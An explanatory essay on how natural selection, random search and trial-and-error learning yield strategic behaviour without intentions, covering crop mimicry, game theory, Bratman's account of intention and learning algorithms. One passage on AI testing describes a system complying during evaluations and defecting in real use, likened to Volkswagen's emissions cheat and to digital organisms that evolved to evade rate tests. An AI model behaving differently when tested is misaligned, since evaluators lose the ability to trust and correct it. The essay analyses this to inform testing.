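# Strategic behaviour without intentions: what natural selection, random search and learning algorithms can produce without plans

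## What counts as strategy, goal, plan and intention

Behaviour is strategic when it succeeds because of how others respond to it. A poker player's bluff succeeds if the other players fold, and a shop's promise to match every discount succeeds if its rivals stop discounting. People often think such moves through beforehand, but natural selection, random search and the algorithms that train AI systems can also produce bluffs and disguises without having to work out in advance what an opponent will do. One of the best-documented examples is a weed that grows in rice fields.

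### A weed that looks like rice

Barnyard grass (*Echinochloa crus-galli*) usually sprawls along the ground and has red stems. In the paddies of China's Yangtze basin, another form grows upright, with green stems and compact leaves, and its seedlings are hard to tell from rice. *Hiding in plain sight* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2019) attributes this resemblance to weeding, which farmers in Asia have traditionally done by hand. They pull up the weeds they recognise, and the ones they miss set seed. Over hundreds of generations, some strains have come to look very like rice.

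Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov, whose own example was rye. In McElroy's account (*Vavilovian Mimicry*, 2014), rye began as a weed of wheat and barley and came to resemble them in early farmers' fields. It then outgrew them on cold, poor soils, until people were sowing it as a crop. The farming practices that shaped rye are lost, which is one reason barnyard grass, which can still be studied, matters so much.

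The genetic evidence for it came in 2019. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, the research team's own account, says the team grew more than 800 samples of the weed in one experimental paddy, with three replicates of each, and recorded their appearance. Differences that persist when all the plants share a field are probably inherited. The team then sequenced 328 samples. According to Zhejiang University's release *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019), the mimics had less genetic diversity than the non-mimics, a sign that their population once shrank to a few survivors, and the two lines split about 1,000 years ago. One of the genes that showed signs of selection controls how far the side shoots lean. The split dates to the Song Dynasty, when the region's population and its demand for rice were growing fast. Farmers may also have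 weeded harder then, but this is a guess from the history that the genomes cannot confirm.

The mimic has never become widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the main rice region of the United States, where farmers rely on machines. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, speculates that without hand weeding there is little selection for looking like rice. If so, a green stem is strategic because it helps the mimic only where someone inspects stems, whereas a deeper root would help in any dry soil, whether or not anyone inspected the plant.

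The inspector need not have a mind either. McElroy names three roles in such mimicry: the model (the crop), the mimic (the weed) and the operator, which has to distinguish between them. The operator can be a sorting machine. Balloonvine seeds, for example, are so close to soybeans in size and shape that machinery cannot separate them. McElroy would also count herbicides as operators, so that a resistant weed mimics a resistant crop. That stretches the idea, since surviving a poison seems more like surviving a drought than passing an inspection.

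Saying that the grass disguises itself in order to escape can be useful for prediction, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. The resemblance misleads farmers and persists because it misleads them, which is enough for functional deception. But nothing in the grass represents a farmer or escape. The farmers did have an intention, which was to get rid of the weed. So which of the words that people use for a clever opponent still apply to the grass?

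### Strategies and policies

"Strategy" still applies, at least as game theorists use the word. They group situations that a player cannot tell apart into a single "information set", and define a strategy as a function *s* that assigns an action *s*(*h*) to every information set *h*.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small game in which an evaluator tests one copy of an AI system and, depending on the result, releases a second copy for real use. Each copy can comply with the evaluator's wishes or defect. If the system cannot distinguish a test from real use, both situations belong to one information set and the system has two strategies, always comply or always defect. If it can distinguish them, there are two information sets with two actions each, which gives four strategies. One of these is to comply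 in the test and defect in real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars followed this strategy, using software that detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode.

Under this definition, the cars can have a strategy without scheming. Barnyard grass has one too, which is to grow a green stem whatever happens. Kovařík and colleagues point out that evolutionary game theory does not need players who deliberate. Organisms whose choices bring high payoffs reproduce faster, so those choices become more common.

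Machine learning uses the closely related term *policy* for the rule, learned or evolved, that maps what a system observes to what it does. Unlike a strategy, which is defined as part of a game with specified players and payoffs, a policy is the rule a particular system actually follows. In a modern AI system, the policy usually consists of a very large set of numbers, which *training* adjusts. In the simplest form of trial-and-error training, the system acts and the training process scores the result with a number called the *reward* (say 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one). The process then adjusts the policy's numbers so that behaviour that preceded high rewards becomes more frequent. After many repetitions, the system may play very well.

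A "reward" is a number that determines which behaviour the training process strengthens. The word can mislead newcomers by suggesting a treat that the system is hoping for. The policy may contain no representation of the reward, and it can keep running after training and rewards have stopped. Weeding similarly determined which variants of barnyard grass survived. Both are cases of *selection* in a broad sense, meaning a process that tries variants and keeps or strengthens those that did better, without predicting which will.

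### What a plan requires

A chess program that searches ahead is the clear case of planning. Suppose it looks only two moves deep. It lists its own legal moves, works out the position that each would lead to, and lists the opponent's possible replies. It then scores every position at the end of these lines, counting a queen as 9 points, for instance, and a pawn as 1. For each of its own moves it assumes the reply that would leave it worst off. Finally it plays the move whose worst outcome is best. In symbols, it chooses the move *m* that gives the highest value of

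min over replies *r* of score(*m*, *r*).

Suppose the program's queen can capture a pawn that another pawn defends. The capture gains 1 point, but after the recapture the program is 8 points down. A quiet move that loses nothing scores 0, so the program leaves the pawn alone. It doesn't need to have lost queens in earlier games to make this choice. Real programs search much deeper and score positions more subtly, but they follow the same kind of steps.

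The program's rules of chess, together with its assumption about replies, make up a *world model*, which is internal information used to predict the results of different actions. The score serves as a *represented goal*, an internal state that stands for an outcome (here, roughly, winning) and steers action towards it. A *plan* is a course of action chosen by using a world model to compare possible results with a represented goal. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, draws on research on learning and defines planning in nearly the same way, as the simulation of outcomes from future decisions using a model of the environment.

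A thermostat falls short of this, though perhaps not in every respect. Its setting stands for a temperature, and it switches the heating on when the room is colder than that. On a generous reading, the setting is a represented goal. If so, a goal can exist without a plan, because the thermostat never predicts and compares how warm the room would be in an hour with the heating on and with it off.

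When someone touches a hot pan, a reflex circuit through the spinal cord pulls the hand away. Natural selection kept this reflex because it prevents burns, but nothing in the circuit needs to represent an unburnt hand. *Habits* are similar, except that an individual acquires them during its life. It repeats an action because the action was rewarded in the past, without predicting the result.

The word "strategy" applies to behaviour produced with or without planning. One noughts and crosses program might plan by searching through every continuation before it moves. Another might play without planning, by looking up the position in a table that somebody filled in by copying the first program's choices. The two make the same move in every position, so they have the same strategy, and a game theorist would treat them as the same player.

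### Intention as commitment

Planning in this sense is still not quite intending. The most influential account of the difference comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1984) argues against the older view that an intention is just some combination of desires and beliefs. A person can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend to do both. Intentions, unlike desires, have to fit together into a single plan that the person could carry out if their beliefs are true. People also settle on one of two equally attractive options, and it is hard to see how desire alone could explain that.

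On this view, commitment sets an intention apart. In *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, Makowski (2016) draws the details from Bratman's later book. Someone who intends to go to Japan next month treats the question of whether to go as settled and tends not to reconsider it, though new information can reopen it. The intention controls what the person does when the time comes, and until then it leads to further reasoning about tickets and hotels. Human plans of this kind are also partial, so the traveller can decide to go long before choosing a hotel. Bratman's explanation is that thinking takes time, and people who constantly reopened every question would get little done, alone or with others.

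Game theory's notion of a strategy includes none of this. A strategy is complete from the start, whereas a traveller's plan has gaps. A strategy is also a mathematical object, which cannot resist reconsideration or prompt anyone to book a hotel. Bratman notes in a footnote that "plan" can mean either an abstract structure, perhaps a partial function from circumstances to actions, or the state of mind of having a plan. He is writing about the state of mind. Finding that an animal or a program follows a certain strategy identifies the function but does not show that the animal or program has the state of mind.

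On Bratman's account, a person can aim at a result and bring it about intentionally without having intended that result. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a difficult target in each. He knows that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but trying for both is sensible because it improves his chance of hitting one. If he hits the first target, he hits it intentionally, since he was trying to and it took skill. Bratman argues that although he intended something, he cannot have *intended* to hit that target, because he stood in the same relation to the second one, and to intend to hit both would be to intend what he knew to be impossible.

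Not all philosophers accept that intentions are states of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a rival view, inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, on which intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it. One difficulty for this view is that a walker who has taken a wrong turning may still intend to go home by the shortest route, despite no longer being on the way to doing so. Bratman's account has a further advantage for questions about weeds and programs because it describes what an intention does, so one can look for anything in a brain or a computer that does the same.

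*Plans, Planning, and Intention* challenges Bratman on different grounds. For Bratman, an intention ends deliberation about what to do and starts deliberation about how to do it. In model-based reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning in which the learner also builds a model of its surroundings), the two happen together, because simulating a course of action already includes the means. This seems right about how such a learner arrives at a choice, but it explains much less about what keeps the learner to that choice afterwards, which is the role of commitment. A simple chess program has plans but hardly anything that deserves to be called intention, because it searches afresh at every turn and drops the line it had rated best if another scores slightly higher after the opponent's reply.

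A machine could have an intention, in the sense of a commitment to a goal or plan that guides later action and reasoning. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketches a design for an artificial agent whose existing plans limit how much further reasoning it has to do. Such an agent keeps to its plan and works out the details as it goes. Whether any given machine has an intention depends on how it works inside.

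### The process and what it produces

When behaviour looks clever, people tend to ask whether there is a plan behind it. They may be asking whether the process that produced the system was aiming at this behaviour, or whether the system itself is aiming at something, and answering one question does not answer the other.

Natural selection does not represent goals or make predictions, yet it produced human beings, who plan, as well as barnyard grass, which does not. A system can therefore have intentions even if the process that made it had none. Nor does a system have intentions just because its makers did. Engineers intentionally built the thermostat and wrote the software in Volkswagen's cars, but neither product has intentions. The cars only followed a rule that was part of the company's plan to cheat the emissions test.

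Behaviour alone does not show what kind of history produced it. Kovařík and colleagues compare the Volkswagen case with an experiment on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve inside a computer. The experimenters wanted to exclude organisms that copied themselves too fast, so they measured copying rates during test episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves fast except during the tests. The car used the same strategy because people had designed it to, whereas the organisms evolved it while the experimenters were trying to prevent it.

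It helps to distinguish the developers of a trained AI system, who have intentions, from the training process, which adjusts numbers according to reward, and from the resulting policy, which may or may not contain anything like a goal or a plan. Kovařík and colleagues argue that, for testing, it is enough that a system behaves *as if* it were reasoning strategically, and a tester who wants to catch a cheating car does not need to settle what the car represents. But whether a system actually reasons strategically matters once circumstances change. If farmers began growing rice with purple stems, the green-stemmed weeds that mimic rice would stand out at once. Farmers would pull them up for many generations before a purple-stemmed strain took over, if one ever did, whereas a person in disguise would change clothes the same day.

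## How natural selection produces strategies

Three facts are enough to explain how barnyard grass came to look like rice: some seedlings had greener stems than others, green-stemmed plants tended to have green-stemmed offspring, and under hand weeding the green-stemmed plants left more offspring than red-stemmed ones. Biologists call these variation, inheritance and differential reproduction. Where all three occur together, the types that leave more offspring make up a growing share of the population. The process stops without variation, so if every weed in a paddy is already green, weeding reduces their number without making them greener.

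The payoff of many behaviours depends on what the rest of the population does. Threatening a rival works well among animals that back down and badly among animals that fight. Evolutionary game theory models such cases by treating strategies as inherited and payoffs as gains or losses in offspring.

### The replicator equation

Suppose that type *i* makes up a share *x*ᵢ of a population and earns an average payoff of *f*ᵢ, while the population as a whole earns an average of *F*. The replicator equation gives the rate at which the type's share changes:

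rate of change of *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × (*f*ᵢ − *F*).

If a type makes up 10% of the population and earns 3 where the average is 2, its share starts to grow at a rate of 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1, or ten percentage points per unit of time. If it earns the average, its share stays the same, however high that average is. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, because the equation multiplies the difference from the average by the type's share.

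In species with separate generations, a type's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by *W*ᵢ/*W*, where *W*ᵢ is the average number of surviving offspring for that type and *W* is the average for the whole population.

The equation leaves out mutation, which produces new types. As *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) points out, it also leaves out genetic drift, the effect of luck on which individuals reproduce. For a real, finite population, the equation therefore gives the expected change from selection, and the actual change varies around it.

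### Hawks and doves

The standard example is the hawk–dove game, which goes back to 1973 work by the biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleague George Price. Animals of the same species often settle disputes by display and seldom fight to the death. A common explanation at the time was that restraint benefited the species. Maynard Smith and Price showed that it could also benefit the individual.

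Two animals compete for a prize, such as a patch of food, worth 4 units of fitness. Each is either a "hawk" or a "dove", two types within one species. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury lowers its fitness by 10. A dove only displays, and retreats if the other animal attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, so each averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3. When two doves meet, each gets the prize half the time, so each averages 2.

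| Payoff to | when meeting a hawk | when meeting a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk | −3 | 4 |
| a dove | 0 | 2 |

These payoffs come on top of whatever the animal would have had anyway, so −3 means fewer offspring than usual.

If a share *p* of the population are hawks and animals meet at random, then on average

a hawk earns −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 7*p*,

a dove earns 0*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 2*p*.

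When 40% are hawks, a hawk earns 4 − 2.8 = 1.2 and a dove earns 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. Neither type does better, so the shares stop changing. If hawks rise to 50%, they meet each other more often and earn only 0.5 against the doves' 1, so their share falls. If they drop to 30%, they earn 1.9 against 1.4 and their share rises. The return to 40% is gradual. If every animal leaves ten offspring plus its payoff, a population that starts with 50% hawks will have about 48.8% in the next generation and 47.8% in the one after that.

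The 40% is the value of the prize divided by the harm from an injury. More harmful injuries would mean fewer hawks, and if the value of the prize exceeded the harm, hawks would take over completely.

No animal calculates the 0.4 in the biologist's equation. A hawk attacks whether hawks are rare or common, and a dove always retreats. People who knew the payoffs could reach the same figure by careful reasoning. If each of them attacked with a probability of 40%, none could gain by being the only one to change, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The mix alone therefore does not show whether reasoning or selection produced it.

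### What makes a strategy stable

An *evolutionarily stable strategy* is one that no rare alternative can invade once nearly the whole population follows it. Write *E*(*S*, *T*) for the payoff of following *S* against an opponent who follows *T*. Then *S* is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative *T*, either

*E*(*S*, *S*) > *E*(*T*, *S*),

or *E*(*S*, *S*) = *E*(*T*, *S*) and *E*(*S*, *T*) > *E*(*T*, *T*).

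A rare mutant almost always meets individuals playing *S*, so its payoff against *S* matters most. Its few encounters with other mutants make a difference only if it does exactly as well against *S* as everyone else does.

Always playing hawk is not evolutionarily stable with the numbers above, because in a population of hawks a dove earns 0 while the hawks earn −3. Always playing dove is not stable either, since a lone hawk among doves earns 4 while the doves earn 2. Attacking with a probability of 40% each time is stable. Every strategy earns 1.2 against this strategy, *S*, so a mutant does as well against *S* as *S* does against itself, and stability depends on the second condition. If the mutant, *T*, attacks with probability *q*, the difference *E*(*S*, *T*) − *E*(*T*, *T*) is 5(*q* − 0.4)², which is positive for every *q* except 0.4, so the mutant cannot spread.

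A population in which every animal attacks 40% of the time differs from one in which 40% of the animals always attack and the rest never do. With only two types, the stable proportion is the same in both cases. With three or more, some stable mixtures of types do not correspond to any evolutionarily stable strategy. Where each strategy beats one rival and loses to another, their shares of the population can rise and fall in turn, and the payoffs determine whether they settle down.

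### A lizard's rock–paper–scissors

Male side-blotched lizards near Merced, California, develop orange, blue or yellow throats in the breeding season, and their behaviour differs with the colour. The biologist Barry Sinervo marked and recaptured them over many years and saw how they compete (The New York Times, 2026). An orange male fights for a large territory and guards as many as six females. A blue male guards one or two on a small territory and cooperates with blue neighbours. A yellow male has no territory and mates in secret with females that other males are guarding. Orange males take females from blue ones. Yellow males do well against orange ones, who have too much ground to watch, but blue males usually chase yellow ones off.

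Sinervo and Lively (1996), in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, estimated the payoffs from field data and used them in a model that predicted the three colours would rise and fall in turn. The colours did so in the field over six years. Each colour could invade one of the others when it was rare, and the third could invade it when it was common.

Six years is hardly more than one cycle, so the longer record matters. In *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017) fitted the step-by-step replicator equation to yearly counts that began in 1990. The fitted payoffs had the same circular pattern: yellow did best against orange, blue against yellow and orange against blue. Each colour also did worst where it was common. The researchers also drew on an experiment from 1999, in which they had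 stocked three other rocky outcrops with laboratory-bred young. They made a different colour common on each outcrop, so that the new populations started out of step with the original one. Within ten generations, all four were cycling roughly together.

Weather seems to explain why they became synchronised. According to the fitted model, if temperature and crowding always stayed at their average levels, the population would reach a fixed mix of all three colours within about eight years, even from a lopsided start. Hot summers and changes in density alter the payoffs, so selection moves the population towards a different mix almost every year. The observed cycle of four to five years therefore results from both the game between the males and a climate that keeps disturbing it.

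Both analyses assumed that the colours came from three versions of one gene, and this turned out to be wrong. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, compared the DNA of orange and blue males and found one region that differed. All 44 orange males had two copies of an "orange" version, while 42 of 45 blue males had at least one copy of a "blue" version. No third version distinguished the yellow males, most of which were genetically like the blue ones.

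Corl and colleagues propose that a male with a blue version turns blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he does not. Fourteen years of field counts fit this idea, because blue and yellow males became common in the same years, when orange males were scarce. Some yellow males also turn blue late in the season, typically when a territory becomes vacant. Nobody has tested the proposal in controlled breeding experiments, because the males do not develop their colours in captivity.

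The correction undermines the genetics of the earlier models, including the one from 1996, but not the cycle observed in the field. It may even explain the cycle better. In simulations by Corl and colleagues, one form of the new model completed a cycle in six generations, close to the five years seen in nature, whereas the three-version model took 44. With a population of 100, the three-version model also lost one of its versions in 91% of trials, compared with 3% for a two-version model in which 40% of the males with a blue version became yellow.

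If the proposal is right, the lizards inherit two strategies, not three. Orange males follow a fixed strategy. Males with a blue version guard a territory if they have one and sneak if they don't, which game theorists would count as a single conditional strategy. A male without a territory does better by sneaking than by not mating, and he can follow the rule without knowing how many orange males there are that year.

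A conditional strategy also solves the problem of how such a game could begin. If each of the three strategies needed its own mutation, they would have to arise one after another, but a population with only "rock" and "paper" soon loses rock. If a single inherited rule already produces both blue and yellow males, one more mutation is enough to add the third type.

The resulting balance is stable only against the types already in it. Three colours of the common wall lizard had coexisted for millions of years when a new form arose with a set of sexually selected traits that changed how the males compete. Uller and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism*, show that the old colour variants disappear as this form spreads.

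### Genes and the multiplicative-weights algorithm

Computer scientists have long used the *multiplicative-weights* algorithm, which resembles natural selection, to choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs they can't predict. The algorithm gives every option a weight. After each round it multiplies each weight by 1 + *η* × (that option's payoff), where *η* is a small number that controls how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If two options start with half the weight each, *η* is 0.1, and the payoffs are 1 and 0 in every round, the better option has 52.4% of the weight after one round and 72.2% after ten.

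An algorithm's *regret*, in the technical sense, is the difference between what the best single option would have earned and what the algorithm actually earned. Although the rule uses only past payoffs, its average regret per round is guaranteed to come close to zero over many rounds, even if the payoffs vary unpredictably, provided that *η* suits the number of rounds. If *η* is too large, the weights change too much in response to recent payoffs, and if it is too small, they hardly change.

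Chastain and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, showed that sexual populations under weak selection follow this rule. In their game, the players are genes. A gene's options are its variants, or alleles, and the weight of each option is that allele's share of the population. All the genes in a body receive the same payoff, the organism's fitness, so this is a coordination game, with no conflict between the players.

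An allele may do well alongside some alleles of other genes and badly alongside others. Sex keeps reshuffling the combinations, so over the generations each allele occurs in many different bodies. Its share grows according to its average fitness across all of them, which an earlier version of the work (2012) calls its "mixability". When selection is weak, meaning that all the fitness values are close together, successful combinations spread so slowly that reshuffling breaks them up faster than selection can build them. The alleles' separate shares then describe the population almost completely.

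The result shows that a population can carry out a learning algorithm although nothing in it stores a weight or looks up a payoff. The weights are proportions of copies, and they change because some bodies leave more offspring than others. The same kind of update also appears in models of how an individual learns by trial and error. It's less clear how much the equivalence explains. Barton, Novak and Paixão, in *Diverse forms of selection in evolution and computer science*, note that researchers in computer science, statistics and economics have each discovered the algorithm independently. They think one could equally use the equivalence to explain why natural selection works so well or why the algorithm does.

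The mathematical results are also weaker than the comparison may suggest. *Game changing mutation* points out that Chastain and colleagues did not show that the process settles down or that it raises fitness at every step. *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (2015) relaxes the assumption of weak selection and derives a limit on each gene's regret that holds whatever the other genes do. In this wider setting, however, the regret is defined using a quantity that is not exactly the allele's expected fitness.

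More generally, results that rely on weak selection may not hold when selection is stronger. Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, found that the order in which selection ranks strategies can change as selection gets stronger. This can happen with only two strategies if more than two players interact at once, and it was already known from examples with three or more strategies. They studied competing strategies, not genes within a body, so their finding does not contradict Chastain and colleagues.

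### Regret and the E. coli experiments

In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura gave an influential account of how efficient selection is as a way of learning. While a better type is spreading, the population still contains many individuals of the worse type, so it grows more slowly than one that was well adapted from the start. Kimura called the lost growth the *substitution load* and showed that it is proportional to the information the population gains about its environment.

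A hypothetical colony of bacteria starts with 100 cells of type A and 100 of type B. In each generation the A cells double, while the B cells only replace themselves. After ten generations there are 102,400 A cells and still 100 B cells. If all 200 cells had been A from the start, there would be 204,800, so the mixed colony is one doubling behind. In exchange for that lost growth, its composition has gone from an even split to almost all A. That is a gain of roughly one bit of information, the amount gained by learning the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

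This cost is measured against an imaginary population that didn't need to adapt. McGee and colleagues quote the biologist Joseph Felsenstein's remark that it arises because "natural selection is less efficient than divine intervention." Critics objected to calling it a cost, since a population that adapts is better off than one that doesn't.

McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, tested Kimura's relation on laboratory populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and found that the results did not fit it. This led them to ask how to measure the load when conditions vary from place to place or over time. Any fixed mixture of types then has some unavoidable mismatch that is not due to the slowness of selection. So they replaced Kimura's load with regret, which compares the growth of the evolving lineage with that of a fixed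 reference mixture in the same sequence of environments.

With that change they could prove that the information a population gains never exceeds its regret. After three generations, the invented colony has 900 cells but could have had 1,600, a regret of 0.83 doublings, while its shift in composition amounts to about 0.50 bits. Over further generations, both numbers approach 1. The limit, which keeps Kimura's insight as part of a wider theory, holds even if the environment changes arbitrarily or payoffs depend on how common each type is, and the results of the *E. coli* experiments are consistent with it.

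McGee and colleagues also conclude that selection is "asymptotically optimal", meaning optimal in the long run, for the basic problem that evolving populations face. The invented colony never falls more than one doubling behind the all-A colony, however long the experiment lasts. That gap averages at most a tenth of a doubling per generation over ten generations and a thousandth over a thousand, so in the long run the two colonies grow at practically the same rate.

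This kind of optimality concerns a long-run average, so a population can be badly adapted for a long time, or die out, before selection achieves it. It also depends on which types are available. If a type C that tripled every generation never arose by mutation, selection could still be optimal without it. Evolved organisms therefore need not have the best possible design. McGee and colleagues find that selection gains information more efficiently than comparable processes in complex environments, but they compare it with other ways of learning from results. An engineer who already understood the environment would not need to learn about it that way.

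### What selection cannot do

A population gains information only about conditions it has already met. Suppose that after ten generations the colony's surroundings change so that B cells double and A cells only replace themselves. The colony has 100 B cells among 102,500, and they need ten more generations to equal the A cells in number. Nothing in the earlier generations could have kept more B cells in reserve in case conditions changed. An organism can respond much faster if selection has already given it a rule for doing so. The yellow male who turns blue when a territory falls vacant adjusts within one season, presumably because males have met vacant territories many times before.

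Selection also cannot favour a harmful change because it would lead to a benefit later. A chess program that searches deeply enough will give up its queen if that leads to checkmate in three moves. But if a useful trait requires two mutations and the first is harmful without the second, selection makes the first rarer from the start, however useful the pair would be. Random genetic drift can still preserve the first mutation for a while, especially in a small population. Selection can, however, produce organisms that give up an early benefit for a later one. A tree that spends years growing before it sets seed gives up early offspring for later ones, and selection can favour this because such trees have left more descendants over their whole lives.

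Biologists often picture fitness as height in a landscape. A population that can only climb may get stuck on a low hill, with a valley between it and a mountain. How serious this problem is depends on the shape of the landscape, which researchers can now measure for simple cases. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026) studied three proteins that control genes by attaching to short stretches of DNA. For each protein, they measured how strongly 30,000 different DNA sequences regulated a gene engineered to make the cell give off light when active.

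All three landscapes, in which height represents the strength of regulation, had thousands of separate peaks. Most were low, with weak or moderate regulation, and high ones were rare. Even so, series of small improvements led to the high peaks more often than chance would predict, so the inability to cross valleys matters less here than one would expect from the number of peaks. However, a bacterium benefits from climbing only where stronger regulation helps it.

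Even climbing is not guaranteed once payoffs depend on what others do. *Game changing mutation* describes sexual populations whose average fitness rises steadily until it reaches a local peak. That picture suits genes that share a body and therefore a payoff. Hawks and doves do not share one. If *p* is again the share of hawks, the average payoff in the whole population is

*p*(4 − 7*p*) + (1 − *p*)(2 − 2*p*) = 2 − 5*p*².

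Animals in an all-dove population average 2. A single hawk among them gets 4, so hawks spread, and the average falls as *p* rises, until at 40% hawks, hawks and doves both average 1.2. All the animals now do worse than the doves did before the first hawk appeared, and selection keeps the population at that mix. People in this position might agree to stop fighting and punish anyone who broke the agreement.

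## How random search and trial-and-error learning produce strategies

Suppose a task consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and only one combination is right. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, so a program that guesses at random each time needs about a million tries on average.

A program that improves one combination step by step can be far quicker. It starts from a random combination, flips one switch at random, and undoes the flip only if the score falls. Say the score is the number of correct switches and ten are wrong at the start. Half of all flips will then correct something, so the first improvement takes two tries on average. Once only one wrong switch remains, finding it takes 20. The whole search takes about

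20/10 + 20/9 + … + 20/1 ≈ 59 tries.

This works only because partial success earns partial credit. If the score is 1 when all 20 switches are right and 0 otherwise, nearly every flip leaves it at 0. The program keeps these flips because they don't lower the score, so it moves among the combinations at random. It then needs about 1.1 million flips on average, slightly more than blind guessing, because it often returns to combinations it has already tried. With even coarse partial credit, such as one point for each group of five switches that are all right, the average falls to about 300 flips.

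A scheme that works only when it is complete is hard to find without foresight. A fraud might need a forged deed, a rented office and a friend at the bank, with any two of them useless without the third. A fraudster can assemble all three by working out what they will achieve together, but a process that keeps only what has already worked would have to hit on all three at once. Barnyard grass could come to resemble rice gradually if a slightly greener stem was already enough for a few farmers to mistake it for the crop. When an elaborate strategy appears and nobody seems to have planned it, a useful question is whether simpler versions of it also worked.

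### Random search over policies

The switches could also be entries in a policy. Suppose two shops each charge a high or a low price every day. If both charge the high price, each earns 3, and if both charge the low price, each earns 1. If only one charges the low price, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. The second shop starts high and then copies the first shop's price from the day before. The first shop's policy has three entries: its opening price, its price after the second shop charges high, and its price after the second shop charges low. Each entry can be high or low, so there are eight possible policies.

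Random search draws policies at random, tries each one for ten days and keeps the best. Always charging the low price earns 14, with 5 on the first day and 1 on each of the other nine. Two of the eight policies start high and stay high as long as the rival does, and each earns 30. The other five earn between 16 and 29. Ten draws include at least one of the two best policies 94% of the time.

On any single day the low price earns more, whatever the rival charges, so the winning policy looks like the work of someone who foresaw retaliation. The policy is strategic, since it pays only because of how the rival responds. Yet the search that found it just added up earnings and had no information about the rival's rule.

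If the rival cut its price first, one of the two best policies would cut too and the other would stay high. This rival never cuts first, so both policies earn the same and the search keeps whichever it drew first. Selection shapes only the parts of a policy that get used, so an unused part may look like a threat by accident.

Sampling whole policies at random soon becomes hopeless as the policies get larger. If a policy picks one of 15 prices in each of 225 situations, there are about 10²⁶⁴ possible policies. A search among that many has to start from some policy and improve it.

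### Evolution strategies

Many policies are neural networks, which turn inputs into actions using adjustable numbers called weights. An *evolution strategy* makes a batch of copies of the network, adds small random changes to each copy's weights, and tests every copy on the task. It then shifts the original weights towards the changes in copies that scored above average and away from the changes in copies that scored below. For example, if a weight is 2.0, and a copy with 2.1 scores 7 while a copy with 1.9 scores 5, the weight moves up. The method needs only one total score per copy and doesn't need to work out which action or weight earned it.

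It doesn't even need a batch. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a search much like the switch-flipping program. It changes all the weights of a single network slightly at random and keeps the change if the network's error does not rise. They compared this with *gradient descent*, the standard way to train neural networks, which calculates the direction of change that would reduce the error fastest and takes a small step that way. For very small changes, they proved, the random search amounts to gradient descent with noise added. If the change to each weight has a typical size *s*, the average step points straight down the slope and has length

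*s*/√(2π) ≈ 0.4*s*,

however steep the slope is. A variant that sometimes accepts harmful changes takes longer steps on steeper slopes, as ordinary gradient descent does. In simulations, the match also showed up with changes of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

A single step is very different from this average. By the same formulas, in a network with a million weights, the random part of a step is about 700*s* long, while the progress is 0.4*s*. The progress accumulates over many steps because the random parts point in different directions and largely cancel out.

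Researchers have recently used evolution strategies to train language models, which can have billions of weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, cited by a commenter on the online essay *Optimisation*, found that the method behaves differently from gradient descent in this setting. Evidently, two methods can take the same average step in a limiting case and still produce different results in practice.

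### Cross's learning rule

Both methods score a whole policy at a time. Reinforcement learning, the usual name for trial-and-error training, can also adjust a policy after each action. One of the simplest rules, which the economist John Cross proposed in 1973, connects reinforcement learning directly to natural selection.

The learner chooses each action *i* with some probability π(*i*) and receives a reward *r* between 0 and 1. If it has just taken action *j*, it makes these changes:

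π(*j*) rises by *r* × (1 − π(*j*)),

every other π(*i*) falls by *r* × π(*i*).

A reward of 0 changes nothing, and a reward of 1 makes the learner certain to repeat the action.

Suppose action A always pays 0.8, action B always pays 0.3, and the learner currently chooses A 40% of the time. If it picks A, the probability of A rises by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If it picks B, the probability of A falls by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The expected change is therefore

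0.4 × 0.48 − 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.12.

In a population where 40% of the members are type A, with fitness 0.8, and the rest are type B, with fitness 0.3, average fitness is 0.5. The replicator equation from the previous section then gives type A a growth rate of 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.12, the same number.

The match is general. Let *E*ᵢ be the expected reward from action *i*. The learner takes action *i* with probability π(*i*), which raises π(*i*) by *E*ᵢ(1 − π(*i*)) on average. It takes each other action *j* with probability π(*j*), which lowers π(*i*) by *E*ⱼπ(*i*). Adding these up gives an expected change of

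π(*i*) × (*E*ᵢ − the average reward over all actions),

which is the replicator equation with probabilities in place of population shares. The actions compete inside one learner as types compete in a population.

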